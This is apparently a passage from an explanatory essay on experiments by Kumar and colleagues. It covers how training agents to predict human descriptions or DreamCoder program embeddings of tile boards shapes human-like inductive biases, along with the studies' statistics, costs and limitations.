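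The objection is weaker for the game. The researchers did not tell participants which rules are simple, so the lines and squares reflect people's own idea of simplicity. The players were a different group, and Kumar and colleagues followed the protocol of their earlier experiments. In the eight-rule study, they describe the introduction for players as a short prompt about revealing two-dimensional patterns for points. Players who had heard nothing about simple rules still did better on the GSP boards. They may have expected simple shapes from the start or learned to expect them over 24 boards, but in either case they showed the preference without the instruction.

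These flaws matter less when comparing two agents, because both play the same boards and any difference in difficulty affects both. But if habits that neural networks share help on the control boards, an agent that lost some of those habits would do worse there, and its performance gap would move towards the human one even if it had learned nothing about what people expect.

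## Training the agent to predict people's descriptions of the boards

The baseline agent trained only on boards made by people, yet it did better on the control boards. In their 2022 paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Kumar and colleagues kept the boards, the rewards and the basic design of the agent, but also trained it to predict, as it played, how people would describe the complete board.

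### What people wrote

Kumar and colleagues recruited a new group of people on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to describe the 500 GSP boards. Each participant described 25 boards, and 9 to 12 people described each board. That makes between 4,500 and 6,000 descriptions, by roughly 180 to 240 people. The researchers asked for as much detail as possible. They told participants that someone else should be able to reproduce the whole board from the description, and that detailed descriptions might earn a reward.

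People followed these instructions to very different degrees. On one board, the whole left column and the upper halves of the two middle columns are red. One participant wrote only "An axe", and another thought it might be a hammer. A third described the board column by column, and a fourth defined coordinates and used them to list the red squares. Many descriptions fall somewhere in between. For example, one participant counted the nine red tiles on another board by column, then added that they looked "like an uneven U shape".

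For comparison, the researchers also produced synthetic descriptions from a template that opens with "The reds are in:" and lists the row and column of every red tile. The uneven U, for example, becomes nine pairs of coordinates. Because each board had several human descriptions, a program shuffled the order of the pairs to make several synthetic versions as well.

A synthetic description always specifies the board exactly, without mentioning lines, letters or other shapes. It is also longer, on average, than what people wrote. The shortest human descriptions leave out much of what the template includes; many different patterns could be described as an axe, for example. If the agent benefited mainly from complete information about the board, the synthetic descriptions should have been the better training target.

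### From sentences to 768 numbers

Each embedding that the agent learns to predict has 768 numbers. The embeddings come from a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, in the SentenceTransformers software package. The developers trained this version on pairs of related texts, moving the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unpaired texts further apart.

The agent's loss depends only on distances between embeddings. If the agent predicts a hammer, the error is probably small when the participant wrote "an axe" and larger when they wrote "a checkerboard". The language model, which was trained on text unrelated to the tiles, therefore determines how much each mistake is penalized.

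### One training step

Suppose the hidden board is the axe, and the agent has uncovered three red tiles in the left column. The encoder, a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, receives the current grid, with each tile red, white or still covered. The encoder's output goes to two places.

The agent's LSTM has 120 units. From the LSTM's state, the agent computes a probability for each of the 16 tiles and picks the next tile to uncover according to these probabilities. A small head of two fully connected layers outputs 768 numbers, which are the agent's prediction of the description's embedding. The description covers the whole board, including the tiles that the agent hasn't seen.

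The training program knows the whole board, so it can compare the prediction $\hat\psi$ with the embedding $\psi$ of what people wrote. It squares the difference for each of the 768 numbers and takes the average, which is the mean squared error (MSE). The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c_{\text{task}} \cdot \frac{1}{768}\sum_{i=1}^{768} (\hat\psi_i - \psi_i)^2 .$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded moves more likely but limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. Kumar and colleagues set $c_{\text{task}}$ to about 0.49. The share of the training signal that came from the descriptions also depends on the sizes of the two losses and how strongly they respond to changes in the agent's weights, so this value alone does not determine it.

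The head branches off before the LSTM, so errors in the predicted description don't directly affect the LSTM, which still learns from reward alone. The head has no memory, but it hardly needs one in this game because the current view shows every tile uncovered so far.

At test time the agent needs neither descriptions nor its head, and the researchers had not collected any descriptions of the control boards.

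Kumar and colleagues trained two more agents in the same way for comparison. One predicted the embeddings of the synthetic descriptions. The other, which they call the autoencoder agent, predicted the colors of all 16 tiles on the complete board. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, but this agent's task is harder because most of its input is still covered. All three agents trained on the same boards as the baseline, for the same number of episodes.

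### The best prediction is an average

Early in a game the agent can't know which board it is playing, so it can't predict the description exactly. What should it predict? Let $x$ be the current view and $m$ any prediction the agent might make. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \psi - m \rVert^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \psi - \bar\psi(x) \rVert^2 \mid x\big] + \lVert \bar\psi(x) - m \rVert^2, \qquad \bar\psi(x) = \mathbb{E}[\psi \mid x].$$

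(The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean average out to zero.) The first part is the uncertainty that remains whatever the agent predicts. The second is zero only if $m$ equals $\bar\psi(x)$, the conditional mean, so that is the best prediction. Written out over the possible boards $b$, it is

$$\bar\psi(x) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, \psi_b ,$$

where $\psi_b$ is the average embedding of the descriptions that people gave for board $b$. To get this right, the agent has to weigh every board that fits the uncovered tiles by its probability, and so it has to learn something about which boards are common in training. The same formula holds for the autoencoder agent, with tile colors in place of $\psi_b$.

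The two targets can still lead to very different averages. Suppose the agent has uncovered the left side of a U and one tile of its base, and only two boards are still possible, a narrow U and a wide one, which are equally likely. In the grids below, R is a red tile and a dot is a white one. The third grid gives the best prediction for each tile, with 1 for red and 0 for white.

```
narrow U      wide U       average of the tiles

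. . . .       . . . .       0    0    0    0
R . R .       R . . R       1    0    ½    ½
R . R .       R . . R       1    0    ½    ½
R R R .       R R R R       1    1    1    ½
```

The average of the tiles has five tiles at one half, so it is not a U. Even this best possible prediction has a mean squared error of $5 \times 0.25 / 16 \approx 0.08$. The best prediction would be the same if those five tiles were independent coin flips, which would allow 32 different boards, most of them irregular. So the best tile prediction at this point doesn't show that both candidates are Us.

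Suppose that people describe both boards as "a U shape". The two embeddings are then identical, so the agent can predict the embedding with zero error before it knows which U it is playing. To do that, its encoder must respond to something that narrow and wide Us have in common. With 32 irregular boards, the best prediction would be quite different, because people would describe most of those boards in other words. Predicting descriptions therefore rewards the agent for recognising the shared concept, which predicting tiles does not do in this position.

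This example illustrates how descriptions might help, but it is not a finding by Kumar and colleagues. Their experiments measured how the agents play, and several kinds of encoder could produce the same play. The example also simplifies the data, since participants who followed the instruction to be detailed would have mentioned the width of the U, and the two embeddings would then be similar at best.

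A more fundamental limit of the argument is that the tile predictions for the two cases differ as soon as the agent uncovers one of the five uncertain tiles. With two Us, one red tile determines the other four, but with coin flips it gives no information about them. A network that predicted the tiles perfectly in every possible view would therefore have learned the complete distribution of boards, including the Us, and descriptions couldn't add anything to that. If descriptions have an advantage, it must come from what a small network learns most easily from fewer than 500 boards and how it generalizes to boards it has never seen.

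The same mechanism would explain why descriptions could hurt performance on irregular boards. An agent whose features respond to U shapes and lines will sometimes detect what looks like part of one, try to complete it, and uncover white tiles, a mistake that people presumably make too.

### Human descriptions reversed the baseline's pattern

Kumar and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times and ran every trained agent 15 times on each set of test boards. They compared scores with a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed scores to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The table shows which kind of agent did better on which boards.

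| What the agent predicted in training | Did better on | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Control boards | < 0.0001 |
| The 16 tile colors (autoencoder) | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
| Human descriptions | GSP boards | < 0.0001 |

Of these four, only the agent that predicted human descriptions did better on the GSP boards than on the control boards, as people do. It did better than the baseline on the GSP boards (p < 0.0001) and worse on the control boards (p = 0.021). It also had the best GSP score of any agent in the study.

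The decline on the control boards is the most interesting of these results, because an agent that had only become a better player would have improved there too. It is also the weakest statistically. Kumar and colleagues report nine comparisons for their co-trained agents, including agents that predicted programs instead of descriptions. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0056, and the decline's p-value of 0.021 is well above that. The agent's better performance on GSP boards than on control boards would easily pass, and so would the opposite result for the agent with synthetic descriptions.

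The contrast between those two agents is the experiment's firmest result. Both trained on the same boards and had to predict 768 numbers from the same language model, yet they ended up with clear preferences in opposite directions.

The autoencoder agent's results are harder to interpret. It did much better than the baseline on the GSP boards (p < 0.001), and its performance gap was not significantly different from zero. But showing that two agents differ requires comparing their gaps directly, not just finding that one gap is significant and the other isn't. In a draft of the paper, Kumar and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder agent's improvement did not come from a human-like inductive bias. In the published version, they only note that its pattern of performance differs from people's. The weaker wording fits the data better, because an agent that improves on new boards made by people,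 and no longer does significantly better on control boards, may have learned part of what people expect.

This experiment also seems to reduce some of the doubts about the control boards. If the agent that predicted human descriptions had lost some habit that networks share, that could explain some of its decline on those boards, but that alone would not have made it better at GSP boards.

### More information about the hidden board

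At every step of training, the training program corrected all the co-trained agents with information about tiles that were still covered, while the baseline agent learned from points alone. This extra information could explain the difference in performance.

The extra information in the targets probably explains why the autoencoder agent and the agent with synthetic descriptions played better than the baseline. Kumar and colleagues report that both targets improved performance uniformly on GSP and control boards. But the extra information can't explain the reversal. The 16 tile colors fully specify a board, so no human description can contain more information about it. If the amount of information explained the reversal, the autoencoder agent should have had at least as large a performance gap as the agent that learned from people's descriptions.

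To check their experiment with programs, Kumar and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to guess a hidden tile on GSP boards, then had agents predict that network's internal features, which are neither language nor a plain list of tiles. They report that these agents improved on both sets of boards but not selectively on the GSP boards. So predicting a long list of numbers derived from people's boards is not always enough to produce a human-like pattern.

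These controls leave open a more modest interpretation, in which human descriptions may have helped the agents learn regularities already present in their GSP training boards without adding a new prior. An agent that learned those regularities more thoroughly should do better on new GSP boards and might do worse on anything else. The difference may not matter to an engineer, but it does matter for the claim that language is a source of human priors. One test would be to train agents on control boards, with people's descriptions of those boards, and see whether they still end up better at GSP boards.

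### How much comes from the sentence encoder

RoBERTa had learned from a very large amount of human text before it processed any descriptions of tile patterns. It may represent axes as similar to hammers, and squares as similar to rectangles, because people write about them in similar ways. Some of the human-like structure in the training targets could therefore come from the language model rather than the participants.

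The synthetic descriptions passed through the same encoder but did not produce a human-like agent. That result rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that embeddings from a pretrained language model are enough on their own.

They do not rule out a subtler version. The encoder learned from ordinary text, which "an uneven U shape" resembles much more than nine pairs of coordinates in random order do. Two synthetic descriptions of quite different boards can differ in only a few digits, while two descriptions of the same board list the same digits in different orders. An encoder trained to capture the general meaning of a text may well give all of them nearly the same embedding, except for differences due to the length of the list. The agent would then have learned little more from the synthetic descriptions than how many red tiles to expect. So the human descriptions differ from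 the synthetic ones both in containing concepts and in being the kind of text that the encoder handles well.

Other experiments could separate the two. One could replace the pretrained encoder with word counts, so that a description's embedding records only how often each word occurs in it and contains no knowledge from other texts. If agents trained on word counts still did better on GSP boards, the participants' choice of words would explain most of the improvement. Another experiment could shuffle the human descriptions among the boards. This would keep the text and the encoder but break the link between each description and its board, so any remaining effect could not come from what people saw in a particular pattern.

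A third is to write synthetic descriptions that do name shapes, such as "a U, three tiles wide". Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these could work as well as human ones, and say they deliberately made theirs as literal as possible. The hard part would be choosing the right concepts for the template, which the participants did for them. If such templates succeeded, it would mean that the concepts matter and that people are only a convenient source of them. The published experiment can't separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of abstraction, because it compares human descriptions that often name concepts with machine-made ones that never do.

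### Differences in tuning

To choose training settings, such as how fast a network's weights change, Kumar and colleagues tried 200 combinations for the baseline and 200 for the co-trained agents. They trained an agent with each combination for 100,000 episodes and judged it by its training reward. They did not use the test boards in this search, so they did not select settings for making agents more human-like.

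But the two searches ended in different places:

| Setting | Baseline | Co-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Formula each unit applies to its input | ReLU | tanh |
| Steps of play in each environment before an update | 2,048 | 8 |
| Examples per correction of the weights | 16 | 256 |
| Passes over the same data | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00052 | 0.00038 |

Any comparison between the baseline and a co-trained agent therefore also compares two sets of settings. This affects two of the main results, the improvement on GSP boards and the decline on control boards. Training an agent with the co-trained agents' settings but $c_{\text{task}} = 0$ would show how much the settings contribute, and would take only 15 more runs.

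Tuning can't explain the differences among the co-trained agents, since they all used the same settings. The researchers had first run a separate search for each kind of co-trained agent, but the searches led to similar settings and similar training rewards. The agents would have looked much alike judged by training reward alone, and only the results on the control boards showed that they had learned different things.

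A smaller concern is that the agents share one value of $c_{\text{task}}$ even though their targets are on different scales. Guessing one half for every tile gives the autoencoder agent a mean squared error of 0.25. Many sentence encoders scale their embeddings to length 1, and if this one does, the average square of the 768 numbers is $1/768 \approx 0.0013$. The same coefficient would then apply to errors of very different sizes. The separate searches could have corrected for this, but reportedly no correction was needed, so it is probably not a serious problem. It does not affect the comparison between human and synthetic descriptions if their embeddings have similar scales.

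These checks do not replace an independent replication, and none seems to have appeared. The early version of the study by Kumar and colleagues shows the same pattern for detailed human descriptions, synthetic descriptions and tile colors. However, it lists identical training settings, so its results may come from the same or overlapping runs. Binz and colleagues report the finding in their review of meta-learning but add no new data. They write that descriptions improved the agents' performance and made their biases more human-like, but performance improved only on the GSP boards.

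### The price of a description

The descriptions cost $1,844 in total, or $3.69 per board, at about $12 an hour. Each description cost between 31 and 41 cents. At that cost per board, descriptions of all 65,536 patterns on a four-by-four grid would cost about $240,000. The seven-by-seven grids used in the 2020 experiments allow about 560 trillion patterns.

The method doesn't need a description of every pattern, and 500 boards were enough here. But those 500 were the patterns that people had produced most often, and the boards are so small that a few hundred examples cover much of what people expect. Kumar and colleagues call the cost of collecting enough descriptions the method's main bottleneck, and say that it could become "prohibitively expensive" in larger environments. In richer scenes it may also be harder to get people to mention the features that matter for the task, because a scene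 such as a photograph of a kitchen contains far more to describe than 16 tiles.

They suggest several ways to get more out of a small number of descriptions. One is active learning, in which the training program selects the situations whose descriptions would help it most, and people describe only those. Another is to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, on the existing descriptions and use it to describe new situations. People could then score the model's descriptions for how well they capture the relevant concepts, which takes less time than writing their own.

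If a model writes most of the descriptions, though, the agent learns people's priors less directly. The model may describe common patterns much as people would but describe unusual ones differently, and those are the patterns for which human descriptions would be most informative. People scoring the descriptions would catch this only if they noticed what a description leaves out.

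## Short general descriptions compared with detailed ones

The NeurIPS paper used only detailed descriptions. In the early version of the study, Kumar and colleagues also asked people for short, general descriptions of the same 500 boards and trained a separate agent to predict them. This agent exaggerated the human pattern. It beat people on the GSP boards but did worse than the nearest-neighbour heuristic on the control boards.

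### What the two prompts produced

The detailed prompt was the same as in the NeurIPS paper and asked for enough detail to reproduce the board. The brief prompt told people to be "as general as possible", to use as few words as they could, and to focus on "the pattern of red squares as a whole and not individual squares". Both prompts mentioned a possible reward, which in the brief prompt was for concision.

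About ten people described each board under each prompt, so each board has about 20 descriptions, half of them detailed and half brief.

One of the boards is a wide U with an empty row beneath it:

```
R . . R
R . . R
R R R R
. . . .
```

Under the brief prompt, people wrote "A U shape" and "A wide letter U". Under the detailed prompt, one answer mentions a square cluster of white boxes near the top and a red shape like an upside-down table. Another gives the number of red squares as eight out of 16, lists the rows and columns they fill, and ends with "squares in the shape of a U". Detailed answers can contain the same concept as brief ones, along with a lot of other material.

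A short description can still carry a lot of information. If a U must be upright, one tile thick, at least three tiles wide and at least two high, then "A U shape" narrows the 65,536 possible patterns on a four-by-four grid to 18, which differ only in size and position.

The details a description leaves out may matter as much for training as the ones it includes. An agent that has to predict "a U shape" for all 18 boards can ignore the size and position of the U, as with the narrow and the wide U. Detailed descriptions usually mention size and position, so the encoder has to keep track of them too.

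### An agent that overshot people

Both agents that learned from people's words did better on GSP boards than on control boards, as people do. The agent that learned from brief descriptions had the best GSP score of any agent, better than people's, but also the worst control score, worse than people's and the heuristic's.

An agent that knew only that red tiles tend to touch would do about as well as the heuristic, so an agent that does worse must have expectations that lead it to the wrong tiles.

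Kumar and colleagues suggest that these expectations come from the concepts in the text. People mention squares, boxes and clusters even in detailed descriptions, but such concepts make up most of brief descriptions, so an agent that learns to predict brief ones may absorb these concepts very strongly. The researchers call the result a "superhuman" bias toward abstraction. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the agent's features to confirm it.

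The brief descriptions also help separate the effect of abstraction from that of human authorship, which the NeurIPS experiment could not do. People wrote both the brief and the detailed descriptions of the same boards, but the agents still ended up with different biases, so human authorship alone can't explain the difference.

The evidence is weaker than for the main result. Kumar and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the scores but no significance tests, and the NeurIPS paper does not include the condition.

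### Why a larger gap can be a worse match

A simple model shows how one tendency could produce all of these results. Suppose that a player often has to choose between a tile that would complete a shape and a tile that local statistics favour. On GSP boards, the shape tile is red 80% of the time and the statistical one 50%. On control boards, the figures are 40% and 60%. A player who completes the shape in a share $s$ of these choices is right with probability

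$$0.5 + 0.3s \ \text{ on GSP boards and } \ 0.6 - 0.2s \ \text{ on control boards.}$$

| Player | $s$ | Right on GSP boards | Right on control boards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows local statistics | 0 | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| Person | 0.6 | 68% | 48% | +20 |
| Always completes the shape | 1 | 80% | 40% | +40 |

These numbers are invented, but their order matches what Kumar and colleagues found. The first player resembles the baseline agent, and the last resembles the brief-description agent. If the heuristic is right 45% of the time on control boards, the last player does worse than the heuristic there, and the person does slightly better than it.

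The difference between the two kinds of board grows as $s$ rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the player is becoming less like the person. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless write in a figure caption in the NeurIPS paper that a higher performance gap "indicates more human-like behavior". That holds only for agents whose gap is smaller than people's. The early version has a similar problem. Its introduction claims that more abstract descriptions lead to more human-like biases, but its results describe an agent that went further than people in both directions.

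It would be better to measure how far an agent's gap is from people's. In the table, the gap of the player who always completes the shape is 20 points from the person's, and the gap of the player who always follows statistics is 30 points away, so an agent can overshoot the person's gap and still match it more closely than the baseline does. But an agent can also match the gap exactly and perform worse than people. A player who is right 60% of the time on GSP boards and 40% on control boards has the person's gap of 20 points but scores lower on both. An agent should therefore come close to people on each score, though even then it may be choosing different tiles.

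### How much of the overshoot comes from the test

The agents had trained on GSP boards for a million episodes before the test, whereas people had no training on either kind of board. This gives the agents an advantage on GSP boards that is unrelated to how strongly they expect shapes.

People may have had an advantage over the agent on control boards. Each person played 24 boards of a single kind, so someone with control boards could notice that neat shapes were rare and stop expecting them. The agent could not adjust this way because its weights were fixed and its memory covered only the current board.

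Both advantages make an agent look as if it has overshot. An agent that started with the same expectations as people might still beat them on GSP boards and lose to them on control boards. But the detailed-description agent took the same test after the same number of episodes, and it had a smaller gap. The test conditions may therefore explain some of the difference between the brief-description agent and people, but not the difference between the two agents.

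Researchers could reduce both problems with little effort by letting people practise on GSP boards before the test and by comparing the agent with people's play on only their first few control boards.

### Abstraction as a setting

If the wording of a prompt can push an agent beyond human levels, someone has to choose how abstract the descriptions should be, and it isn't clear that the brief prompt produces the right amount of abstraction. People given that prompt had to ignore individual squares, which they have to choose between when playing the game. They may well describe a board more abstractly than they think about it while playing.

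The prompts may also have changed something besides abstraction. The embedding of one person's description of board $b$ can be written as

$$\psi_{bj} = \psi_b + \varepsilon_{bj},$$

where $\psi_b$ is the average for the board and $\varepsilon_{bj}$ is what is peculiar to person $j$. Ten people who describe a clear U in as few words as possible will write nearly the same thing. Ten people who describe it in detail may count tiles, list columns or talk about the white squares, so $\varepsilon_{bj}$ is probably larger. The agent can't predict that part from the board. Brief descriptions may therefore have had a stronger effect partly because they were a cleaner training signal. (For odd boards it could be the other way round, if one person writes "an axe" and another "a flag".)

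The descriptions Kumar and colleagues already have would show how much people differ under each prompt. A further experiment could keep the detailed descriptions and increase $c_{\text{task}}$, the weight of the description loss. If that also made the agent surpass people, signal strength would be at least part of the explanation.

Calibration looks straightforward for this game. A researcher could train agents on different mixtures of brief and detailed descriptions, pick the mixture that brings their scores closest to people's, and check the match on new boards. People's scores are inexpensive to collect: Kumar and colleagues paid 100 players $2.25 each for about ten minutes. The total of $225 was about an eighth of what the descriptions in the NeurIPS paper cost.

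But calibration weakens one attraction of the method, which is that descriptions should carry people's priors without anyone having to measure them. On this evidence, descriptions shift the agent toward human priors, but researchers can tell how large the shift should be only by measuring how people play. A mixture that works for tiles may not work for another task, so researchers might have to repeat those measurements for each new task.

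### What human-likeness costs

Bringing the brief-description agent closer to people would make it better on control boards and worse on GSP boards. In the simple model, a person's mixture of choices never gives the best score. Suppose that a share $q$ of all boards are control boards and that a player can't tell which kind it has. Raising $s$ changes the overall success rate by

$$0.3(1-q) - 0.2q = 0.3 - 0.5q$$

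per unit of $s$. If fewer than 60% of the boards are control boards, the best policy is to complete every shape, and if more than 60% are, it is to follow local statistics every time. Imitating the person costs points in either case. A player that could tell the two kinds of board apart would do better still, and would have even more to lose by becoming human-like.

Kumar and colleagues argue that human-like systems are worth the effort because they would be easier to interpret and to work with. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes human-like systems from human-level ones, which match or exceed people's accuracy. A system can solve problems correctly by methods unlike any person's, or make human-like errors and score lower. The paper lists better collaboration and better simulations of people among the benefits of human-like systems. The argument from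 simulation is the easiest to accept. If a designer wants artificial players to test how hard a new puzzle will be for people, those players should struggle where people do.

Collaboration is less clear-cut, because a partner with different weaknesses can be more useful. In the table, a person is right 68% of the time on GSP boards, and the player who follows local statistics is right 60% of the time on control boards. A team that gave each kind of board to the better player would match both figures. If the second player were a copy of the person, the team would be right only 48% of the time on control boards. The real baseline agent also does better on the boards where people do worse. However, the team would need to know which kind of board it had, and the person would have to trust moves that look odd.

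People seem to care about more than an AI partner's score. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people making decisions in a game alongside an AI partner preferred partners that were considerate of their intentions, and the partner's actual performance had no significant influence on their preferences. The considerate partners contributed as much to the team's performance as egocentric ones did.

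Being considerate in this sense is different from having human priors. An agent can predict that a person will try to complete the U, take that into account, and still choose a better tile itself. The method of Kumar and colleagues does not separate the two, because it uses one encoder both to predict descriptions and to choose moves. A separate network that predicted people's moves would leave the agent's own play unchanged, but it would not make the agent's moves easier to anticipate, as shared biases are supposed to do.

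There is a loose parallel in language models. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), small models trained to respond in more human-like ways scored lower than before on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they did worse when the text did not contain the answer and better when it did. The paper tentatively suggests that the models had become more inclined to fill gaps with imagination, as people do. The brief-description agent's errors on control boards also look like a habit of filling gaps, but the training was so different that the resemblance is only suggestive.

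The strongest reason to preserve a human-supervised agent's competence on boards with irregular patterns is that people are poor at them too. If the agent sees half a U in an irregular pattern and tries to complete it, a supervisor who also sees half a U is unlikely to object until the tile turns out to be white.

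## Training the agent on programs that draw the boards

A short computer program can also describe a board. An instruction to draw three sides of a square is about as compact as "a U shape", and a computer can search for such programs without anyone writing descriptions. In the NeurIPS paper, Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a parallel experiment with programs instead of sentences. They varied how abstract the programs were by allowing or forbidding reusable subroutines.

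Program induction is the search for a program that produces a given result. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, explain why the choice of programming language matters so much for it. The language determines which hypotheses the search can express, and it acts as a prior because shorter programs count as more probable. If $\rho$ is a program and $f$ stands for each command in it, its prior probability in the language $L$ is

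$$P(\rho \mid L) = \prod_{f \in \rho} P(f \mid L).$$

If the six commands are equally probable, each additional command divides a program's probability by six. A board is simple in this sense if the commands can draw it in a few steps.

### Six drawing commands

The programs steer a pointer around the four-by-four grid. The command `move` takes it one tile forward, `left` and `right` turn it on the spot, and `pen-down` and `pen-up` control whether it colors tiles red. The sixth command, `fork`, runs a smaller program and then returns the pointer to where it was, but any tiles colored along the way stay red.

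Take the narrow U:

```
. . . .
R . R .
R . R .
R R R .
```

Kumar and colleagues do not spell out how the pointer starts or whether lowering the pen colors the tile under it. Assume that it does, and that the pointer starts with the pen up, facing right. From the top of the U's left arm, this program draws the board:

```
right  pen-down  move  move  left  move  move  left  move  move
```

A program loses 10 points for each red tile it misses and 1 point for each `move`, `left` or `right` with the pen down. Coloring a tile that should be white gives a score of −∞, since no command can turn it white again. The program above scores −8 because it makes six moves and two turns with the pen down. Its first turn doesn't count because the pen is still up. Without the last move, the program would lose 7 points for its actions and 10 for the missing tile, scoring −17. One extra move would color the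 white tile above the right arm and bring the score to −∞.

The search tries every starting tile and keeps the best score. If lowering the pen colored only the tiles the pointer reaches afterwards, the program could start one tile higher, and the extra move would bring the score to −9.

`fork` is useful for shapes with branches, such as a T with a bar of three tiles and a stem of two. A program can draw the bar as far as the middle, use `fork` to add the last tile, and continue down the stem from the junction, for a score of −5. Without `fork`, a program that draws the whole bar first has to turn around and go back, and scores −8.

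### How DreamCoder builds a library

Kumar and colleagues found their programs with DreamCoder, which repeats a cycle of three stages. During the "wake" stage, it searches for programs that draw the boards, trying the most promising candidates first. It scores each candidate on how well it draws the board and on its prior probability.

The other two stages are "sleep". In one, a neural network called the recognition network learns to predict, from a board, which commands its program is likely to contain. These predictions guide the next search. Half of the network's training examples come from boards that already have programs. The other half are "dreams", boards that DreamCoder makes by stringing commands together at random and running the result.

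The remaining stage is library learning, which adds reusable subroutines to the language when they shorten the programs written in it. DreamCoder looks for parts that several programs share and chooses additions that minimise

$$\text{size of the library} + \text{total length of the rewritten programs}.$$

Consider a closed ring of eight tiles:

```
. . . .
R R R .
R . R .
R R R .
```

Starting from the bottom left corner, a program can draw it in 11 commands:

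```
pen-down  move  move  left  move  move  left  move  move  left  move
```

The sequence `move move left` occurs three times here and twice in the program for the narrow U. If DreamCoder adds it to the language as a subroutine, say `side`, both programs become shorter:

```
narrow U:     right  pen-down  side  side  move  move
closed ring:  pen-down  side  side  side  move
```

The two programs shrink from 21 commands to 11, and the definition of `side` adds three. But a seventh command also makes each choice in a program a little less predictable. If all commands are equally probable, the total cost falls from

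$$21 \ln 6 \approx 37.6 \quad \text{to} \quad 11 \ln 7 + 1.5 \times 3 \approx 25.9.$$

The factor 1.5 is the penalty that Kumar and colleagues set for library size. If `side` occurred only once, in a single ten-command program, adding it to the library would raise the cost from 17.9 to 20.1, so DreamCoder would leave it out.

Subroutines do not change the drawing score, because the pointer makes the same moves. They do make programs much easier to find. There are about 363 million sequences of 11 commands from a language of six, but only 16,807 sequences of five commands from a language of seven. (These counts ignore the smaller programs inside `fork`.)

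Ellis and colleagues had already tested DreamCoder on a similar drawing problem. They gave it 160 line drawings, half of them for training, and commands for controlling a pen. After 20 cycles, its library contained routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and it could reproduce nearly all of the held-out drawings. Versions that lacked either library learning or the recognition network solved no more than 60%.

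The tile boards needed far less computation. Kumar and colleagues ran four cycles on ten processors, with two minutes for each search and each round of network training. They then repeated the run with library learning switched off and the shared settings unchanged.

### What the agent has to predict

The agent learns to predict the recognition network's last hidden layer, without ever seeing a program. This layer is the list of numbers from which the network computes its final prediction. Judging by the layer's size, the list has 64 numbers. The agent learns to predict them through the same auxiliary loss as in the description experiment, while it plays with most of the board still covered.

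These numbers contain less information about a program than one might expect. Kumar and colleagues trained the recognition network to predict how probable each command is for a board, without regard to order. The following staircase shows what gets lost:

```
. . . R
. . . R
. R R R
R R . .
```

Starting from the bottom left, a program for it is

```
pen-down  move  left  move  right  move  move  left  move  move
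```

The program for the staircase contains the same commands as the program for the narrow U: six moves, two left turns, one right turn and one `pen-down`. A network that only has to predict the mix of base commands can therefore treat the two boards as identical. With `side` in the language, two of the six commands in the U's program are `side`, while the staircase's program has eight commands and can use `side` only once. Training then pushes the network to tell the two boards apart and to place the U closer to the ring.

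This may be how a library makes the target more useful, though Kumar and colleagues do not test this explanation. Library learning also changes which programs the search finds and what the random "dreams" look like, so the recognition network learns from different examples.

This experiment uses no human descriptions, so any human prior in the target has to come from the GSP boards, the researchers' choice of commands, or the preference for short programs. It complements the experiment with descriptions by testing whether agents can become more human-like without them.

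Kumar and colleagues describe running DreamCoder on the GSP boards in general, apparently including the boards they later used to test the agents. The agents did not train on the test boards, but DreamCoder may have chosen some subroutines partly because they shortened the programs that draw those boards. Learning the library from the training boards alone would rule this out.

### Short descriptions and short programs

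To test whether boards that are easy for people to describe are also easy for DreamCoder to encode, Kumar and colleagues compared the lengths of people's descriptions and DreamCoder's programs for the same boards. Longer descriptions tended to go with longer programs when DreamCoder used library learning ($R = 0.18$, $p < 0.001$), but there was practically no relationship when it didn't ($R = 0.02$, $p = 0.682$).

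They then compared the two correlations using a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to estimate how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. The correlation with library learning was significantly higher ($p = 0.0034$).

A completely red board shows why subroutines could matter. A person can describe it as "all red", but a base-language program that goes back and forth across the rows needs 22 commands, because its length depends on how far the pointer has to travel. Once the library contains a subroutine for crossing a row and turning, the program becomes much shorter. Kumar and colleagues also give an example of a library function that corresponds to the same concept as a person's phrase "U shape".

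But the relationship is weak. With a correlation of 0.18, program length accounts for about 3% of the variation in description length. Some of the rest is probably noise, since the prompt asked for detail and people differed greatly in how much they gave. People may also use many concepts that DreamCoder did not find. The correlation is evidence that the library shares some concepts with people, but not that it contains people's concepts in general.

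*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether people form abstractions as DreamCoder does. Sixty people built patterns on ten-by-ten grids from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate result as a "helper" to reuse in later patterns. The researchers compared these helpers with those of a model that, like DreamCoder, saves whatever best compresses the solutions so far.

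In one experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one. The model's helpers and people's helpers were both almost as good as helpers chosen with knowledge of the whole series. In the other experiment, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and people's helpers compressed the complete series better than the model's. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions with future tasks in mind.

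Part of this advantage may come from pooling, because the human library in the comparison consists of the helpers that participants created most often and may be better than a typical person's. The researchers also did not build a model that forecasts future patterns, so how people do it remains an open question. Still, the result is a reason not to treat DreamCoder's compression as a general account of human abstraction. The result matters less for the tile boards, because they come from a fixed collection with no sequence to anticipate.

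Kumar and colleagues also compared the embeddings directly. For a sample of boards, they calculated how similar each board's embedding was to every other's, once for each kind of description and program. The similarities from human descriptions resembled those from programs with a library, while the similarities from synthetic descriptions resembled those from programs without one. They take this as a sign that the level of abstraction affects the embeddings more than whether they come from text or programs.

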